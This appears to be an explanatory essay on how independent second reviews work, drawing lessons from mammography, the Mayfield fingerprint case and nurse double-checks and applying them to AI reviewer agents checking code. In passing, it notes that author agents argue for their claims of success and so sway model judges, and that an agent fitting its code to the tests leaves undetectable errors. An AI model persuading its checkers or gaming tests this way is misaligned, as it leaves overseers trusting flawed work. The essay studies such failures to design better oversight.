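The English system found more cancers than the first reader alone and recalled fewer women. Arbitration explains the lower recall rate, because 6.2% of women would have been recalled if one reader's request were enough. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* reports a similar result from a study at Cambridge University Hospitals, where consensus review reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection.

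Without arbitration, the second reader found extra cancers but also raised many extra false alarms. The Dutch second readers added 612 recalls, of which 530 were false alarms, or about 6.5 for each additional cancer. The first reader raised 3.8 for each cancer found. The labour was fairly cheap. Coolen and colleagues put the cost of a screening examination at €66, of which less than 10% went to the radiologists. If the two readers cost the same, the second readings cost at most about €4,000 per additional cancer, not counting follow-up tests.

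The additional cancers were also less dangerous on average. In the Dutch data, 59% of the invasive cancers that only the second reader found were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Some of these tumours might never have harmed the patient, so the number of extra findings may overstate the benefit of a second reader. The same could happen in code review if the extra defects a second reviewer finds are mostly minor.

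### Hiding the first reader's decision

In English breast screening centres, the software can hide the first reader's decision from the second reader by showing only the word "Entered". *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used this setting to compare blinded and unblinded second readers in CO-OPS data on 1,119,191 women. The second reader was blinded for about a third of the women.

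| | Second reader blinded | Not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader agrees when the first recalls | 61.4% | 67.0% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Cancers detected, out of all found within three years | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Second readers who could see the first reader's decision to recall a woman were more likely to repeat it. When both readers recall a woman, there is usually no arbitration, so copying the decision skips the step that would have caught a false alarm. Blinding was therefore associated with slightly fewer false alarms, but not with more cancers detected. The rates correspond to a d′ of 2.80 with blinding and 2.77 without.

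Unblinded readers don't seem to have copied decisions *not* to recall. Among women at their first screening, second readers recalled about 2.3% of those the first reader had passed, whether blinded or not. The study's counts imply that blinded second readers found 27% of the cancers the first reader had missed, and unblinded second readers found 29%. A colleague's unexplained decision not to recall may have little influence because readers pass about 95% of all women. An author agent, however, usually argues for its claim of success, and Cai and colleagues showed that such arguments make model judges reject fewer wrong answers.

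Nobody randomised the centres to blinding. First readers had no earlier decision to copy, yet they recalled 5.09% of women where the second reader was blinded and 5.35% where the second reader was not, so the blinded centres may simply have had more careful readers. However, Cooper and colleagues found a similar difference in recalls after arbitration within six centres that used both methods.

A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, summarised by Cooper and colleagues, had a different result. The programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Blinding raised the detection rate from 75.5% to 83.1% and false recalls from 2.2% to 2.6% of women screened. These rates give a d′ of about 2.9 with blinding and 2.7 without, so blinding seems to have both improved discrimination and lowered the threshold for recall. When a third reader later arbitrated the disagreements as an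 exercise, the blinded system recalled 2.2% of women and detected 76% of cancers, compared with 2.3% and 72.7% for the unblinded system. The benefit of blinding therefore depends partly on how a programme handles disagreements between readers.

Even when the readers didn't know each other's opinions, their errors weren't independent. In the blinded English group, 4,123 women had a cancer that the programme detected or that appeared within three years. The second reader found 78% of all these cancers, but only 27% of the 1,057 that the first reader missed. The correlation between their misses (phi) is about 0.72. This overlap overstates how often two readers overlook the same visible tumour, because some cancers that appeared later weren't visible on the mammogram, and arbitration may have dismissed others that one reader had spotted.

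The CO-OPS trial tested another way to make readers' errors differ, by giving some second readers the same batch of mammograms in a different order. If both readers tired towards the end of a batch read in the same order, they might miss cancers in the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues report the trial in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*. The readers' accuracy didn't decline, so there was no decline for the new order to spread across different women. According to NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, they recalled fewer women as they worked through about 40 mammograms, with no effect on cancer detection.

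### AI in place of the second reader

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could replace part of double reading by randomly assigning women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also gave the radiologists decision support.

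*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the interim analysis of 80,033 women, 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women were detected in the AI group and 5.1 in the standard group. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.052), and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the later results, detection was 29% higher with AI, at 6.4 compared with 5.0 per 1,000, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower.

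A higher detection rate can include harmless tumours, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which women discover between screenings and which better indicate what screening missed. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the final analysis found 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not clearly worse, and the reduction wasn't statistically significant. The share of cancers detected was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, while specificity, the share of healthy women not recalled, was 98.5% in both groups.

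MASAI is strong evidence that a programme can drop the second human reading for most women without missing more cancers, if good software supports the remaining reader. It is much weaker evidence about independence, because the AI group differed from the standard group in the number of readers, the choice of mammograms that got two readers, and what the readers saw. The software's output could also influence every radiologist in the AI group, which made it a possible source of shared error. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, used the software as a third reader and hid its results from the radiologists. This arrangement did better than conventional double reading. But neither trial compared groups that differed only in whether the radiologists saw the software's output.

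The quality of the software probably matters more than its independence. In Gilbert and colleagues' 2008 study of 28,204 women, one reader with an older detection program found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers found 7.06. The single reader recalled 3.9% of women and the two readers recalled 3.4%, according to *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*.

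Even good software does worse on the cancers that people miss. The comparison of software versions found that the version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of cancers detected at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Some interval cancers leave no trace on the earlier mammogram, so this gap doesn't measure only shared blind spots. Still, a team that judged this software by the cancers radiologists had already found would greatly overestimate how many missed cancers it could catch.

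### The Mayfield fingerprint error

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police sent the FBI an image of a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. An FBI examiner attributed it to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, and two colleagues agreed. In April, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print didn't match Mayfield's, but the FBI still arrested him on 6 May. A court-appointed expert chosen by Mayfield's lawyers also attributed the print to him. On 19 May, the Spanish police identified the print as Ouhnane Daoud's, an Algerian man, and the FBI then withdrew its identification. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reconstructs these events.

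The chapter on causes, *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, begins with how closely Mayfield's print resembled Daoud's. The first examiner marked 15 points where the print from the bag seemed to match Mayfield's, and examiners later used ten of these points to identify Daoud. A computer search had selected Mayfield from a database of more than 47 million people. Such a search lists the prints most similar to the one from the crime scene, so if the right person isn't in the database, it returns the people most easily mistaken for him. A former member of a certification board told the investigators that he had seen 25 to 30 false identifications in 14 years, and all but one involved a candidate from a computer search.

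The examiners also reasoned backwards, from Mayfield's prints to the print from the bag. At five of the 15 points, the print from the bag was blurred or ambiguous, and Daoud's finger has no corresponding feature. The investigators found no sign that the first examiner had noticed these five features before he looked at Mayfield's prints. He seems to have read them into the blurred print because he had seen them in Mayfield's.

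The two FBI colleagues who gave the second and third opinions knew that the first examiner had declared a match, and a panel of outside experts concluded that this had "tainted" their checks. At the time, examiners could choose and consult the person who would verify their result. If that person declined to confirm a match, a supervisor could pick another verifier without recording the refusal. But the Office of the Inspector General didn't find enough evidence that these procedures had caused the error, since four experienced examiners had all found the resemblance convincing.

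The court's expert worked outside the FBI, and the defence had chosen him, so he had little reason to favour the prosecution. But he had never seen two people's prints share eight such points, and he later described how his mind had "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Like the FBI examiners, he had seen the misleading evidence and knew of the earlier verdict. His different employer and incentives weren't enough to prevent the mistake. The case doesn't show whether an examiner who knew only the prints would have avoided it.

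### Experiments with misleading context

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested whether context alone can change an expert's verdict. For each of five fingerprint experts, they took a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match about five years earlier. Two other experts confirmed the matches. A colleague then showed each expert their own pair, claiming it was the pair from the Mayfield case. The experts didn't know they were in an experiment. One again declared a match, three declared a definite non-match, and one found too little information to decide.

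This result is striking, but the sample was very small. No experts re-examined their old pairs without the false story, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency. The story was also unusually strong, because the experts heard that the match had already turned out to be wrong.

A later experiment, *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009), came closer to a normal second opinion. Some fingerprint specialists saw a colleague's conclusions before checking a set of prints, and a control group didn't. Seeing the conclusions made specialists more reluctant to declare a match. They also made fewer errors than the control group, partly because they reached fewer definite conclusions. As in the experiments with model judges, context changed how readily the checkers accepted a match, though not always in favour of the first opinion.

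According to a summary by Forensic Resources, a 2020 article in *Science & Justice* found bias in reviews of bullet and cartridge comparisons when the reviewer knew the first result. It also found that higher-status examiners had a large influence on the outcome of discussions. In a Rhode Island firearms case, examiners wrongly matched two cartridge cases, and Scientific American reports that verification by colleagues who weren't blinded made the problem worse.

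### Blind verification and sequential unmasking

After the Mayfield case, the FBI introduced blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes the procedure. A supervisor chooses an examiner from another team, who is less likely to have overheard discussion of the case. The examiner receives unmarked photographs rather than images from the database search, because those images would reveal that the computer had suggested a match.

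A second examiner might still guess the first examiner's conclusion if the laboratory sent only matches for checking. The FBI therefore also sends some non-matches and inconclusive cases. It considered adding decoy prints, but making them took too much time. To save labour, it reserves blind verification mainly for cases that depend on a single print, where it sees the highest risk of error. In ordinary verifications, the second examiner still knows the first examiner's conclusion.

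An FBI study of fingerprint examiners gives some idea of the benefit of an independent second examination. Accuracy was 99.8% for identifications and 85% for exclusions. A second participant who independently examined the same prints caught all the false identifications and most of the false exclusions. There were so few false identifications that catching them all is limited evidence, and the study didn't compare blind checks with checks by someone who knew the first result. The FBI also reported no known errors in the fingerprint results it issued between 2004 and the 2011 review, but that record wouldn't include undiscovered errors.

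Blind verification doesn't stop a single examiner from reasoning backwards from a suspect's prints. Sequential unmasking addresses this by giving the examiner information in stages. FBI examiners must now record what they see in the crime-scene print before looking at any suspect's prints. If they notice another feature during the comparison, they must mark it on a second photograph, which shows that the observation came later. In the Mayfield case, this would have exposed the five features that the examiner seems to have added after seeing Mayfield's prints, but it wouldn't have helped with the ten points where the prints really did resemble each other.

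The Office of the Inspector General recommended that when two FBI examiners disagree, new people should do a full examination, because it worried that one examiner might talk the other into agreeing. The FBI still expects the two to discuss their reasons before it calls in anyone else, but it now records every disagreement, and a blind verifier checks any identification that went through this process.

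### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, this practice ranges from two separate checks to "primed" confirmation, in which the first nurse's answer guides the second. If one nurse says "that's 5 millilitres, isn't it?", the second may look at the syringe without recalculating the dose. Both nurses then sign the same form, so the record doesn't show whether the second check was independent. Nurses are less likely to follow the procedure when they are interrupted, have a heavy workload or have no colleague available.

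The evidence that a second nurse prevents errors is weak. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that error rates are lower with two nurses than with one. Most of the comparative studies didn't define independent checking or measure how often nurses did it. In the intensive-care study itself, double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses, but nurses double-checked only 260 prescriptions, and 11 of those still had omitted doses.

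An Australian hospital replaced double checks with single checks for certain medicines. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year, according to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*. With so few errors, the hospital could have missed a large change in the error rate in either direction. These studies leave open whether independent double-checking works, because many of them may not have tested it.

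### From people to agents

These systems separated different things, and several of them separated only the people.

| System | Who gives the second opinion | Does this checker know the first conclusion? | Who controls the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded double reading | Another reader | No | The same screening programme |
| MASAI | Software, plus another reader for high scores | The readers see the software's output | The same screening programme |
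| FBI verification in 2004 | Another examiner | Yes | The first examiner could choose the verifier |
| FBI blind verification | An examiner from another team | No | A supervisor |
| Court's expert in the Mayfield case | An outside specialist | Yes | The court, on the defence's choice |
| Nurses' double check | Another nurse | Often | Usually the same ward |

Hiding the first conclusion is easier with agents than with people. Readers in England can switch off the blinding or look through a patient's paper notes, and busy nurses may skip the second calculation. A script can withhold the first verdict from the second reviewer, as long as the reviewer can't find it in the project's files.

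Reviewer agents don't share radiologists' low false-alarm rate. The English readers detected about 82% of cancers while recalling about 3% of healthy women. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the reviewer agents that caught the most errors rejected correct work almost as often as wrong work, so agents need a good arbiter more than radiologists do. But fewer than 1% of screened women had a detected cancer, and author agents make mistakes far more often than that, so second reviews by agents could find many more errors per review than second readings find cancers per mammogram.

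Two people differ more than two sessions of one model, because they have trained on different cases and have different habits, while the sessions share all their weights and differ only in the text they process and in random sampling. The extra cancers that a second radiologist finds are therefore a better guide to the benefit of adding a different model than to the benefit of rerunning the same one. But blinded readers' misses are highly correlated, which suggests that even a different model will overlook many of the hardest defects.

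Agents share only some of the weaknesses of human reviewers. An agent doesn't get tired after 40 reviews if each starts in a fresh session, but it can become less accurate during a single long one. It has no career to protect, but a claim of expert approval can still raise its scores, and Qiu and Gill's critic conceded to a confident reply that cited no code. Removing names, job titles and earlier verdicts from the review request should reduce this influence. If two agents disagree, a new reviewer that hasn't seen their discussion can examine the work, as the Office of the Inspector General recommended for fingerprints.

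An author agent that rewrites its code until all the tests pass closely resembles the computer search in the Mayfield case, because it is searching for code that satisfies those tests. Any errors that remain are ones the tests can't detect. A reviewer that relies on the same tests will miss them too, so it needs test cases of its own.

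## How can a team test whether its reviewers are independent?

A team can test its reviewer agents on its own author agent's work. It needs to run each reviewer several times on artifacts known to be wrong and on artifacts known to be correct.

The wrong artifacts should contain errors that the author agent really made and didn't catch. Hidden tests, customer complaints and later fixes are good sources. For each wrong artifact, the team should find a correct one from another attempt at the same task, as Cuadron and Gupta did, so that a reviewer can't score well just by rejecting, for example, every change to payment code. A person should check the labels, because if the answer key lists a correct function as faulty, every competent reviewer will appear to miss the same fault. Most models in RTLReviewBench seemed to share a blind spot for this reason until Mahmud audited the answer key.

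Each reviewer then checks every artifact at least three times in fresh sessions, with the same files and prompt. A script saves the prompt, model version, settings, token count and full reply, and records a crashed run as a failure, not an acceptance.

### Two reviewers and 40 defects

Suppose the shop collects 40 faulty functions, each with one defect, and a correct version of each. Reviewer A uses the same model as the author, and reviewer B uses a model from another family. The table shows the results of running each reviewer once on the faulty functions.

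| | B finds the defect | B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds the defect | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| A misses it | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If the misses were independent, both reviewers would miss about 16 × 20 / 40 = 8 defects. They actually miss 12. The phi coefficient comes directly from the four counts:

φ = (16 × 12 − 8 × 4) / √(24 × 16 × 20 × 20) = 160 / 392 = 0.41

B finds half of all the defects but only a quarter (4 of 16) of those A missed, so its overall detection rate makes it look twice as useful to this team as it is.

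A second run of A, with the same model, might also have found some of those four defects. The team therefore runs both reviewers again and compares three kinds of pair: two runs of A, two runs of B, and one run of each. A pair rejects a function if either of its reviews rejects it.

| Pair | Defects both miss | φ | Defects found | Correct functions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A twice | 13 | 0.69 | 27 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
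| A and B | 12 | 0.41 | 28 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| B twice | 16 | 0.60 | 24 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

The mixed pair has by far the lowest φ, but it finds only one more defect than two runs of A because B misses more defects than A does. A team should therefore check both φ and how many defects a reviewer adds.

The mixed pair also has to beat the better of the two same-model pairs, not just their average. With θA and θB as the probabilities that each reviewer misses a given defect, as before, the average joint miss rate of the same-model pairs exceeds that of the mixed pair by:

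(E[θA²] + E[θB²]) / 2 − E[θAθB] = E[(θA − θB)²] / 2

A square can't be negative, so apart from chance variation the mixed pair always does at least as well as this average. In the example, the mixed pair has 12 joint misses and the average is 14.5, but running A twice would have given 13. With three runs of each reviewer, the team could average over three pairs of A runs, three pairs of B runs and nine mixed pairs, so one lucky run would affect the comparison less.

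The test needs to include correct functions, because a test with only faulty ones would show the mixed pair's one extra defect but not its six extra false rejections. Giving A a harsher prompt might have had the same effect. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that review agents designed to find every hidden issue can produce many spurious findings. The team could adjust A's prompt until both pairs reject the same number of correct functions, then compare how many defects they find.

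If reviewer B uses twice as many tokens per review as reviewer A, it may find more problems because it reads more of the project. To equalize their budgets, the team can give both reviewers the same token limit, or compare one run of B with as many runs of A as the same money buys.

**Grouping by file.** Suppose the 40 functions are in ten files, four to a file. If A is wrong about how a library used throughout one file works, it may miss all four defects there for the same reason. Kish's formula applies to defects as well as reviewers. If results within a file have a correlation of 0.5, four defects carry as much information as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent ones, so all 40 carry as much as 16. To allow for this, the team can draw ten files at random with replacement, keep all the defects and runs from each, and recalculate the difference between the pairs. After several thousand such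 draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated differences gives a 95% confidence interval.

A difference of one defect would be well within that interval, so a test of this size can reveal only large differences. Even if all the defects were independent, the team would need several hundred defects that A had missed to reliably distinguish a reviewer that finds 25% of them from a repeat run that finds 19%.

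### A planted-defect result that Kwon withdrew

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result*, shows how easily a test without these controls can mislead. In Kwon's pipeline, models from two families review code separately, and each then revises its findings after reading the other's list. The draft title claimed that this "doubles planted-defect detection" without raising the error rate. Kwon's explanation was that seeing the other family's list helps a model find more.

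Kwon planted defects in eight code files and ran each setup three times per file, for 24 runs per setup. The table shows how often the findings included the planted defect.

| Setup | Planted defect found |
|---|---|
| One pass | 14 of 24 |
| Two passes, other family's list visible | 18 of 24 |
| Two passes, other family's list hidden | 22 of 24 |
| octo, an external review tool | 9 of 24 |

The doubling was 18 compared with 9, with a p-value of 0.019. The comparison of 22 with 14 had a p-value of 0.017. Both differences would usually count as significant.

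Kwon had already replaced the original hand scoring, which had counted claims in four runs with empty answers. In the new system, a program searches for keywords that identify the planted defect, and a separate model judges whether each claim is true. To test this model, Kwon gave it 12 true claims altered to make them false and 12 unaltered ones. It rejected all the altered claims and none of the unaltered ones, though it abstained on one unaltered claim. Kwon also derived the keywords again from the differences between the faulty files and their clean copies, and none of the 72 verdicts changed. One file had no clean copy, so its keywords remain unconfirmed.

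Grouping the runs by file removed the result. The original test had treated 24 runs as independent experiments, but there were only eight files, and the three runs of a setup on the same file usually all succeeded or all failed. Better scoring didn't remove the result, since the two low p-values come from the new scorer.

The comparison of 22 with 14 illustrates the correction. The two setups tied on three files, and the two-pass setup did better on the other five. If the setups were equally good, each of those five differences would be equally likely to go either way, giving 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns. In only two of these do all five differences favor the same setup, as they did here, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The p-value for the doubling rose from 0.019 to 0.109. After Kwon also corrected for making four comparisons, the lowest p-value was 0.25.

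Variation between repeated runs weakened the claim further. The two setups with a second pass used identical prompts for the first pass, in which one found the planted defect 15 times and the other found it 20 times. The second pass added only three and two detections, respectively, all in the same file. Kwon didn't record the model versions or settings, so something other than chance may have differed between the runs.

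Kwon also withdrew the explanation, because the setup with the hidden list did no worse than the one with the visible list. And octo had returned nothing in seven of its 24 runs, so it could have found the defect at most 17 times.

The much narrower finding that remains is that the second pass kept the planted defect whenever the first pass had found it. Kwon measured only the planted defects, so a second pass could still lose other valid findings. The withdrawal also doesn't show that a second pass is useless. With eight files, a result is significant only if at least six favour the same setup and none favour the other. Kwon estimates that a new experiment needs 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the effect.

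Kwon also had Codex and Claude Opus review the same code change, and each reported problems that the other didn't. But one used 129,000 tokens and the other 251,000, only one could run code, and each ran only once. The differences between their reports could come from the model family, the number of tokens, the tools or chance.

In a later attempt, a script counted output folders and so reported that all 24 pairs of reviews were complete. Only two pairs had output from every planned reviewer.

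### An audit with clean copies

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. For nearly every paper, the reviewers received one clean copy and three faulty ones. Each faulty copy had one error in a citation, one in a formula, one in a number and one elsewhere in the text. A panel of three models from different families decided which planted errors each review had found. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole papers.

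The false-positive rate here is the share of clearly false flags among all the flags a reviewer raises on clean copies. It shows how far to trust a comment, not how often a reviewer rejects a correct paper. The table compares a one-sentence prompt with a structured prompt of almost 6,000 words. Claude Code used the same model as the first row, but with tools.

| Reviewer | Field | Errors found, short → structured | False flags, short → structured |
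|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics | 36.7% → 53.3% | 1.0% → 5.2% |
| | Machine learning | 43.9% → 72.2% | 5.9% → 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 60.5% → 61.3% | 8.7% → 3.4% |
| | Machine learning | 63.9% → 81.1% | 9.2% → 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Astrophysics | 11.9% → 37.3% | 7.0% → 5.6% |
| | Machine learning | 11.1% → 51.1% | 3.5% → 22.7% |
| Claude Code | Astrophysics | 28.8% → 61.0% | 7.4% → 3.5% |
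| | Machine learning | 34.4% → 73.3% | 7.4% → 6.8% |

The structured prompt raised detection in every row, though barely for GPT-5.5 on astrophysics. Its effect on false flags was mixed. On machine-learning papers, for example, GPT-5.5 made fewer false flags with the prompt (9 instead of 12), but its false-positive rate rose because its total flags fell from 131 to 69. The prompt mainly reduced general comments, which are rarely wrong. A team should therefore report counts as well as rates.

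The type of error mattered even more. Across the stronger systems, 30% of the flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general flags. A reviewer that comments more on formulas will therefore look less reliable overall, so a team has to measure false flags separately for each type of error to compare model families fairly.

The false-positive rates are less certain than the detection rates. When the judges matched reviews to the list of planted errors, their verdicts had correlations of at least 0.90, but the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58 when the judges decided without a key whether a general comment on a clean copy was valid. One of the researchers checked the detection verdicts for a single paper and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected.

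Zubeldia and colleagues also measured φ between six reviewers or groups of reviewers on the astrophysics papers and found values from about 0.2 to 0.54. Their own system, Skepthical, combines models from three developers and looks up the cited papers. Its φ with Claude Code was 0.27 overall and about 0.04 on numerical errors. The lower figure is weak evidence of independence because it depends on so few misses. The published rates imply that Skepthical missed nine of the 45 numerical errors, that Claude Code missed four, and that they had one miss in common. A second shared miss would have raised φ to 0.23.

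Each system also reviewed each copy only once, so these values can't be compared with the φ between two runs of the same reviewer. Skepthical cost $2.41 per paper and Claude Code $1.73, and the researchers didn't test a single-developer ensemble at equal cost. The two systems found partly different errors, but the results don't show that using several model families was the reason.

### Planted errors, historical bugs and human comments

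The answer key also affects how independent reviewers appear. Planted errors are convenient because the team knows where they all are, but they don't include the mistakes the author agent tends to make. As a result, a reviewer that uses the same model as the author will seem more independent of the author than it is.

Planted errors are also often easier to catch and less varied than real ones. Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 real hardware bugs but only nine of 504 planted ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), 68% of the model-written programs had faults in a condition or a boundary, while real students' errors were more diverse. *Tricky²* (2026), a dataset that adds model-written bugs to programs that already contain human ones, acknowledges that naturally occurring model errors would be more realistic but are hard to collect at scale.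 A team with records of its author agent's work can collect such errors more easily.

Historical bugs are real, but a list of them includes only those somebody found. In the example with 40 defects, if the shop's list contained only the 28 that A or B had found, there would be no joint misses, and φ would fall from 0.41 to −0.26. The reviewers would appear to complement each other unusually well because the list left out the 12 defects they both missed. The team should therefore complete the list from other sources before it runs the reviewers. Bugs in older, human-written code may also differ from those the author agent produces.

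Human review comments cover only what people noticed and thought worth mentioning. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) started with 1,987 substantive comments and removed 25 that proved false, which made its answer key more accurate but not more complete. Two people judged whether an AI review had raised the same concerns, and had to quote the passage that did. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human comments into executable tests and found that AI tools often raised different issues from people.

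Many of these other issues are real. Annotators for *CodeReviewBench* (2026) judged that 91 of 150 AI comments identified real problems. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) puts sound findings that no human raised in a separate "plausible" category, so they don't count as false alarms.

Using human comments as the answer key can bias φ in either direction. If both reviewers miss violations of rules that only the shop's staff know, their misses will look highly correlated. But the key leaves out defects that both reviewers found and no person mentioned, which makes the reviewers look less alike.

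A team can use more than one kind of key, but it should calculate φ separately for each. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of the author's real errors and planted errors, and two reviewers independently miss half of the real ones and a tenth of the planted ones. Within each group, φ is 0. If the team combines the groups, φ rises to 0.19 only because the real errors are harder to catch.
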